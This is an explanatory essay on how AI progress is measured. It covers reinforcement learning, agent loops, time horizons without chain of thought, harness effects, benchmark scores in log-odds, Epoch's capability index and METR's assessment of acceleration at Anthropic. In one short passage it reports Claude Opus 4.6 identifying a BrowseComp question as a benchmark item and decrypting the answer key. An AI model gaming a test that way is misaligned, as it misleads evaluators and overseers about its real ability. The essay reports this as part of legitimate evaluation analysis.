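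Karpathy attributes most of the progress of 2025 to this stage. He says it gave developers so much capability for their money that they used computing power they had planned for the first stage, so models stayed about the same size but went through much longer reinforcement learning. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 using the method to improve their models' code, especially inside their own harnesses, Codex and Claude Code. He thinks the results became apparent in November, when coding agents went from "often-work to mostly-work". Both observers are well informed, but neither offers an experiment that separates the effect of this training from everything else that changed.

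The method suits programming and mathematics better than work that no program can grade, such as writing a persuasive essay. Later successes fit this pattern. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations in which AI systems, using only moderately sophisticated harnesses, completed software tasks that would take people months to years. Its claim covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

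### The agent loop

Fixing a small bug shows how written reasoning and tools work together. Suppose an online shop's function multiplies a price by (1 − discount), and a customer with a 20% discount on a $100 order sees a total of −$1,900. A programmer asks an agent to fix the bug.

1. **Plan.** The model writes that it should reproduce the error before changing anything, and requests a run of the shop's tests.
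2. **Act.** The harness runs them and adds the output to the model's text. One test has failed: it expected 80 and got −1,900.
3. **Read the result.** The model works out that −1,900 is 100 × (1 − 20), so the function is treating 20 as a fraction instead of a percentage. It edits the function to divide the discount by 100, and runs the tests again.
4. **Correct.** The first test now passes, but a test of the summer sale, which had passed before, fails. It expected 80 and got 99.8. The model works out that the sale page must be sending the discount as 0.2, searches the project for the line, changes it to 20 and runs the tests once more. They all pass.

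The first edit fixed one page and broke the summer sale page. The model could find this out only by running the tests again, and without a test for that page, it would have reported success. The tools supply facts about the program, and the model decides which facts to look for and what to do about them. Errors add up over many steps, so an agent that can notice and repair its own mistakes can finish much longer jobs than one that can't.

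*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, includes examples of the loop going wrong. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, realised only at the last step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. In another task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 used up most of its queries with an automated script that did not print the answers, so it learned nothing from them. The tools worked properly in both cases, but the model made mistakes in planning and checking.

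### How much a model can do without writing anything

The simplest way to measure what written reasoning adds is to change only the amount of reasoning, keeping the model and questions the same. For example, GPT-5 scored 14% on long multiplications with minimum reasoning and 98% with maximum reasoning. A broader approach is to measure how long a task a model can handle without written reasoning.

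*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a study from September 2026, estimated the time horizon of what was then OpenAI's newest model when it answers without chain of thought (CoT). A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a given rate, here 50%. The researchers used 37 benchmarks from their earlier paper, *Think Fast*. Of these, 31 require a single-token answer, and the other six require something longer, such as a program. The researchers instructed the model to give its final answer from the first token, without planning or checking, and confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning.

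GPT-6 Astra matched or beat the earlier GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score across all 37 was 19.5 percentage points higher. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of these benchmarks.

| Task, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 100 |
| School-level word problems | 84 | 97 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
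| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number-grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

The two models had different instructions, and GPT-5.5 answered each question eight times while Astra answered once. Small gaps between their results therefore mean little, but these differences in testing can't easily explain the large gaps. Subramani found a similar improvement on questions that require several facts in sequence, where Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol without a chain of thought.

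These scores were hard to convert into a time horizon. *Think Fast* had estimated GPT-5.5's time horizon at 3 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under a minute to about an hour. The same method gave Astra 2.5 hours on the single-token benchmarks, with a lower bound of 13 minutes and no meaningful upper bound. Astra had scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and the suite had too few long tasks to show where the model would start to fail.

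The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong. That lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. When they instead removed the benchmarks that Astra had saturated, they got 9 minutes. They think the true figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Their median forecast in *Think Fast* had been that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

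In the comments on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a reader objected to the imaginary benchmarks. The reader thought Astra might well succeed at about half of real tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours, and that the safest conclusion was a horizon "somewhere north of 8 minutes", if the idea of a horizon applies to this model at all. This is a good objection, because the upper limit of one hour comes largely from what the paper assumes about those benchmarks. With only three imaginary benchmarks, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, the upper limit rises to 5.1 hours. A single number also leaves out most of the variation between benchmarks. Among the 16 that gave usable results individually, horizons ran from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a task of spotting sabotage from an agent's actions, with a median of 2 to 3 minutes.

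Written reasoning and tools still make a very large difference. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports METR's estimate for a model released in November 2025 and run as an agent. That estimate, around 4 hours 49 minutes, is nearly a hundred times the 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, a later model, working without a chain of thought. The tasks were different, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

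The researchers also tested why extra text helps by adding a string of counting numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) after each question and again requiring an immediate answer. The numbers contained no information about the problem, yet 500 of them raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12 points, probably because they gave the network more positions at which to compute before answering. Part of the benefit of a chain of thought may therefore come from extra computation, whatever the words are. But the numbers added only about 4 points on computing hashes, which involves a long series of dependent steps, and they lowered the score on one other benchmark. Unlike written reasoning, the numbers can't store an intermediate result for the next step.

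Models that answer without written reasoning may also do different amounts of computation. The Information reported that Astra sends its internal state through the same layers more than once, like the small model in Raschka's example. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Raschka thinks it is highly likely but credits most of Astra's performance to better training methods and data.

### Adding tools and changing the harness

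Models can solve hard math problems with written reasoning alone. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without any tools, according to Willison. The problems were new, so the models could not have learned the answers in training.

Tools help more on some tasks than on others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, code and other tools, according to hugobowne's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Anthropic's results. Because a model with search might find the answers online, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for copying.

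The difference was far larger on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 requests about real-world PDF documents. Zvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a pass rate of 29.8% in the basic set-up, 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. Python can do much of the work of extracting and processing a document's contents, while difficult academic questions depend mostly on knowledge and reasoning, which a tool can only supplement.

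The harness can even change which model looks better. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In December 2025 the CORE-Bench team published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which compares the team's harness, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
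|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |

Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but 36 points higher in Claude Code. The team's leaderboard also lists a lower cost for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code ($87, on its page *Claude Code*) than in CORE-Agent ($169, on its page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*). The team does not know why the results differ, but suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Correcting grading errors then raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%, without any change to the model or the harness.

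METR's comparison came out quite differently. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a harness with little more than the basic loop. It then recalculated the time horizons on many random re-draws of the data, and Claude Code was ahead in 50.7% of them. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own harness in only 14.5% of re-draws. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

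Both findings can be right, because a poorly matched harness can hide much of a model's ability, but more elaborate software may add little once the basic loop works. METR also points out that Claude Code and Codex are designed for use with a human who checks in, while in its tests the agent works alone.

Starace (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* ("scaffold" is another word for harness). Five models each tried 139 general-assistant questions three times in each of three harnesses. One was ReAct, and the other two made the model write a plan before acting. The largest gap between harnesses was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, while GPT-5.5's was only 6. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results did not support this.

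The 28-point gap leaves out runs affected by a software defect. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two harnesses, so the gap may not be due to planning alone. Starace switched off the models' reasoning to save money, so a harness that asked for a written plan may have supplied some of what a chain of thought would normally provide.

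### Whether tool use counts as ability

Critics object that a model has not learned to count if Python does the counting. The same dispute arose over GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the objection in its title.

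This harness kept the model's earlier reasoning available and condensed long histories, but it did not contain a program for solving the games. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the benchmark's usual harness had discarded the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost what it had observed. The same two features tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Raschka lists that model at 7.8%, so tripling it gives only about 23%. Better memory helped both models but can't account for most of the difference between them.

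The objection is stronger for the strawberry question, because Python performs the operation that the model gets wrong. The objection is about what the network can compute by itself, which matters to researchers who study how models represent words and numbers, and to anyone who uses a model where it has no tools or doesn't call them.

The reply is that the whole system is what acts in the world. A shop owner with a broken discount page cares whether the agent fixes it, and a programmer who runs tests is not cheating. Judging the whole system shows what people can get done with it and what harm it could do. By this standard ChatGPT still failed in August 2024, because the user had to decide to run Python. ARC Prize similarly writes in its testing policy that its two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions", and it reports their scores separately.

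Neither answer measures how much better models have become at using tools, which would require giving old and new models the same tools and tasks. Crawshaw offers an informal version of this comparison. Claude Code could write a quarter of his code in February 2025 and nine tenths a year later, and he thinks the harness had hardly improved. This is one programmer's estimate, and the CORE-Bench results show that even when models share a harness, the comparison can depend on which harness they use.

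Some of the contrast in the strawberry comparison comes from comparing a model alone with a model using tools in a loop. But METR also tested the 2024 models as agents. According to Willison, the best of them could manage only tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, compared with nearly five hours for Opus 4.5.

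## What benchmark scores show over eighteen months

A benchmark tests old and new models on the same tasks, so it avoids the main fault of the strawberry comparison. Scores on several benchmarks have risen from near zero to nearly perfect since early 2025.

The largest rise over exactly eighteen months is on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Its makers, Chollet and colleagues, reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% in the paper of that name (January 2025), and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

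When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the leading models scored under 1%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games and the results of a yearly ARC-AGI-2 competition for programs that run offline. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) covers SimpleBench, a common-sense test with questions such as how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan after three minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares two models on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. The software figures come from the CORE-Bench team's runs in Claude Code.

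| Benchmark | Earlier score (%) | Later score (%) | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 (o3, May 2025) | 95.8 (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | Amount of reasoning not matched |
| ARC-AGI-2, offline competition | 24.0 (2025 winner) | 91.3 (2026 winner) | Private puzzles |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8 (January 2025) | 74.2 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | Later model had tools |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1 (March 2026) | 70.3 (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | Eight months only |
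| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | no score at launch | 100 (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | Keeps the model's reasoning between moves |
| SimpleBench | about 38 (o1, late 2024) | about 75 (March 2026) | Rounded figures |
| CORE-Bench (software) | 47 (Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025) | 78 (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | Same harness |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 65.7 (GPT-5.6 Sol, by July 2026) | 72.6 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Later model took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75 |

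The starting scores are low partly because a team that wants its benchmark to be useful for a few years picks tasks that current models fail. Scores on a new benchmark therefore usually start near zero and have little room to move except upwards. Scores on SimpleBench, where o1 already had about half the human score, rose much less over about the same length of time.

The scores in the ARC-AGI-3 rows depend heavily on the test setup and the amount of reasoning, so comparing mismatched results can distort the trend. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this setup in September and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November, a gain of 7.6 points. Switching to the adapted setup raises GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 29.7 points and that of Google's Gemini 4 Argon from 49.8% to 97.5%. In ARC Prize's tests on the standard setup, GPT-6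 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. Maximum effort also cost less, about $26,000 instead of $48,000, because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

On CORE-Bench, replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 raised the score by 31 points, and the grading corrections alone were worth another 17.

### Leaked answers and training towards the test

A score can also rise because a model has already seen the questions. Researchers call this contamination, and it usually happens when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in the model's training data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, says that researchers have documented contamination in many widely used benchmarks. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and people checked it.

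A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* describes how Claude Opus 4.6, working on a search question from the benchmark BrowseComp, identified the question as possibly artificial. It checked known benchmarks until it found the right one, then decrypted the answer key.

The best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year, and four teams passed 85%. Neither route explains these scores, because the organisers keep the puzzles private and the winning programs can run offline.

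Those results do less to answer another objection, that developers train systems for a particular kind of test. Competitors obviously do, since there is prize money. One model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the competition's public leaderboard. That is more than ten times o3's score in 2025, although the puzzles differ, and nobody would expect so small a model to rival o3 at general work. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 therefore shows skill at ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and only other tests can show whether that skill carries over.

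### Why percentage points mislead

The effect of a two-percentage-point improvement depends on the starting score. An improvement from 50% to 52% is barely noticeable, but one from 96% to 98% halves the number of failures, and one from 1% to 3% triples the number of successes.

Log-odds stretch the two ends of the scale. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

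log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

o3's score of 3% on ARC-AGI-2 gives odds of 0.03 / 0.97, or about 0.031, and log-odds of −3.5. GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8% gives odds of 0.958 / 0.042, or about 22.8, and log-odds of +3.1. The difference in log-odds is 6.6. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, which is close to the midpoint between the two.

If the log-odds had risen at a constant pace over the eighteen months, the score would have gone from 3% to about 22% in the first six months, to 72% in the next six and to 96% in the last six. In percentages, this steady improvement would look like a slow start, a sudden leap of 50 points and then a slowdown.

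In log-odds, scores rose by 3.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, at least 5.4 on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 and 1.6 on SimpleBench. Claude Mythos Preview's results give a rough estimate of how much tools matter on Humanity's Last Exam. Tools raised its score from 56.8% to 64.7%, or 0.33 in log-odds, about a tenth of the 3.5 rise. They could help Fable 5.2 more than they helped Mythos Preview, but they would have to help it far more to account for most of that rise.

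Log-odds also have weaknesses. A score of 100% has no finite value, so GPT-6.2 Astra's result on the adapted setup has to be left out. Luck also affects log-odds more when scores are near 0% or 100%. On a test of 100 questions, getting four right instead of three changes the log-odds by 0.30, while getting 51 right instead of 50 changes them by 0.04. A multiple-choice test has a floor above zero, because guessing earns marks, and a test with mistakes in its answer key has a ceiling below 100%.

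*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes a deeper difficulty, which is that AI capability has no scale like temperature's, where each degree is the same amount of heat as the last. Raising a score from 50% to 73% adds one unit of log-odds, and so does raising it from 73% to 88%, but the two steps may not take equal amounts of ability.

The choice of scale can change a conclusion. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models' scores on MMLU and on a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. If the new test lowered every model's score by the same amount, a line through the paired scores would have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale, so the gaps between models were about the same on both tests in log-odds but wider on MMLU-Pro on the other two scales. Six models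 are too few to settle which scale is better.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years. ARC-AGI-2 was saturated in about eighteen months, and OpenAI already describes FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as saturated, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 98%. Tracking models over a longer period requires linking results from several tests, and no single model could usefully take all of them.

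The Epoch AI index, on which GPT-4o scores 128 and o1-preview 134, now does this with 41 benchmarks. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), apply it to models. For model *m* and benchmark *b*, the predicted score is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

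C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ turns log-odds into a proportion, so α times the part in brackets is the log-odds of the score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

A small example shows how the joining works. Take three models and two benchmarks, and let α be 1 for both.

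- An old model takes only the easy benchmark and gets 50%. Its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty.
- A middle model takes both. It gets 88% on the easy one, which puts it 2 units above the easy benchmark, and 12% on the hard one, which puts it 2 units below the hard benchmark. The hard benchmark is therefore 4 units harder.
- A new model takes only the hard benchmark and gets 73%, so it is 1 unit above that benchmark and 5 units above the old model.

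The old and new models never took the same test, so the comparison between them depends entirely on the middle model. Epoch's software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the available scores. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

In this formula, small differences in score also matter more as a benchmark saturates. With α at 1, a model that scores 98% is 3.9 units above the benchmark and one that scores 99% is 4.6 units above it. That one-percentage-point difference equals 0.7 units, compared with 0.04 units near 50%, so a few lucky or badly marked answers can change a strong model's position substantially.

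In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say this is higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Fable 5.2 is 40 points above o1-preview, which OpenAI released 26 months earlier. That averages about 18 points a year, or 28 points in eighteen months, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An average based on two models can't show whether the pace changed between them.

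Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested that in April. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures of progress, ranging from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It first used only the early data and checked how well each curve predicted models released in the following six months, then repeated this with more and more of the data.

A single straight line fit poorly on three measures: the index itself, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Two lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate.

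The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write working code for an unusual machine-learning task, without outside tools. Epoch suggests this is because developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions, though there was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so the acceleration may be weaker in other fields.

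Any single scale also hides uneven capability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so one ranking of difficulty can't fit both. It proposes estimating four abilities for each test-taker instead of one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public benchmark scores don't cover models that companies are using but have not released. In 2026 METR was able to study some of these. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, but did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, though it accepted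 free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse data.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's documents, Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few of the internal benchmarks overlap with the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

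METR found that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

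The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier models scored below their actual ability. That would exaggerate the later rise and count against the figure of 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would support the figure.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, which agrees with Anthropic's explanation in the spring, when, according to hugobowne's page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company attributed the upward bend in its index to advances by human researchers. Even in the autumn, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

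If AI help accounts for most of a doubling, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out with a simple model. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project. The steps are roughly these:

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2).
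2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the first increases, tripling the output takes nine times the work, because the square root of 9 is 3.
3. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more work still.

Cotra allows a range of 4 to 9 at the second step and gets a factor of about 10. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The two numbers are close, but this is weak support because staff voted with emoji on Slack, METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and different assumptions would give Cotra a quite different factor.

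METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Readers can see which kinds of evidence are missing, such as estimates of progress in methods and details of bottlenecks, but they can't check how METR interpreted that evidence. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

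METR kept control of its conclusions, and the redactions do not show that METR is wrong. METR also pressed Anthropic on how much AI was speeding up its research, which is another reason to take the conclusions seriously. In August the company had told the public that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. Its private report gave a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

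METR's figure is for well-specified tasks, and METR says the figure's link to wider abilities is uncertain. News reports often left out this main qualification. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

### A steeper line or a jump

The one conspicuous jump in Anthropic's index is between Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts their scores at about 153 and about 161, based on Anthropic's graph. A gain of that size used to take about six months.

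The steepness of the new trend depends on where the analyst starts it. If it starts at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. If it starts at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast, because the new line begins just before the step. A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a statement by Anthropic that Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend. That fits a one-off gain in Mythos from a larger type of model better than it fits a speedup in everything at Anthropic.

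Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a one-time jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz thinks this reading is untenable once unreleased internal models are included. Including them also raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The data may reflect both a jump and a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replots METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches the data quite well. The slope becomes 1.69 times the old one if it starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the new model. These fits are one user's work and rely on a few points with large errors, with graphs produced by Claude Opus 5.5. They don't amount to a rejection of METR's conclusion. The user's best guess is that the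 pace has now roughly doubled, but was nearer 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026.

The readings are hard to tell apart because they can fit the same past scores. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year. Doubling it gives 30 points in the first year, but so does a jump of 5.5 points followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Over the next eighteen months, the doubled pace would add 45 points and the other slope about 37. Only later models' scores can show which reading fits better, and those models may be hard to score. Most benchmarks in Anthropic's index were already too easy for Mythos Preview, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR is finding capabilities harder to measure as they improve.

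### An audit of the public record

Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public data and concluded that the data could not support the forecast. The resulting audit covers 62 models and 12 benchmark versions, with evidence up to 12 August 2026.

Many forecasts assume that capability grows with the computing power used in training. Only seven of the 62 models have both the training compute estimate and the METR time horizon needed to check this. Compute estimates are missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including all those from 2026, and none of the 35 open-weight models has a time horizon. The values are not missing at random, because the gaps reflect companies' disclosure habits.

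The audit also finds that 52 of its 71 quantitative results (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme, so those results would share any bias in that programme. The percentage probably overstates the concentration, because METR's results cover 26 models, each at two success rates, 50% and 80%. Counting each model once would leave 26 METR results out of 45, or 58%. Costa also selected the sample, favouring records useful for comparing compute with capability, so a different sample could give a different share.

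This matters for trends that combine several benchmarks, but not for the rise on ARC-AGI-2, which was measured on a single benchmark. When METR revised its tasks, seven models had results on both versions, and the differences between the models were about a fifth larger on the new version, measured on a logarithmic scale. A trend that switched from the old version to the new one without correction would seem to speed up.

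Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion of this kind would take about 23 to 31 models with scores on both versions. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. To connect it with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize would also have to run the new tasks on many older models, especially those that scored near the middle of the range, since scores near 2% or 98% provide little information about how the two scales correspond.

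## Measuring progress by the length of tasks

A 40-point gap on Epoch's index means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. METR uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. Its chart has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that *The New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

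### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR published the method in March 2025, and Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe it in detail. It has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task while METR times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4).
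2. An agent attempts the same tasks about eight times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A statistical program fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The first version had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and greatly speeding up a program for testing share trades took eight hours. People spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at the tasks.

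The curve has this formula:

*p* = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length and *h* is the agent's time horizon. As in Epoch's formula, σ turns log-odds into a proportion. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%. Each time the task's length halves, the log-odds rise by β. Epoch estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it took people to do it.

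As an example, suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths.

| Task length | Successes out of 20 | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 17 | 85% |
| 30 minutes | 13 | 64% |
| 2 hours | 7 | 36% |
| 8 hours | 3 | 15% |

The best fit has a horizon of one hour and a β of about 0.585. The same curve gives the horizon for other success rates. An 80% chance of success has log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39, and 1.39 / 0.585 is about 2.4, so the task has to halve in length about 2.4 times. The 80% horizon is therefore about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap for real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

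The shape of the curve was chosen for convenience and isn't a theory of how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and compares METR's curve with exponential decay. Success would decay exponentially if an agent had the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work, much as in the earlier example of a job with 100 steps. The models ranked in nearly the same order under both curves, and their horizons were similar. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on its tasks and on the people who set the times.

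If a model's chance of success decayed exponentially with task length, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). The gap is larger for the models METR tested, which suggests that tasks of the same length vary considerably in difficulty for a model.

### What a two-hour horizon means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert would need for a task, though many people take it to mean that an agent can work unaided for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in half an hour. Another agent might run all night and fail at a task that takes a person one hour. When Shumer writes that he leaves his computer for four hours and returns to finished work, he is describing running time.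 To compare his account with METR's chart, a reader would need to know how long the same work takes a programmer.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

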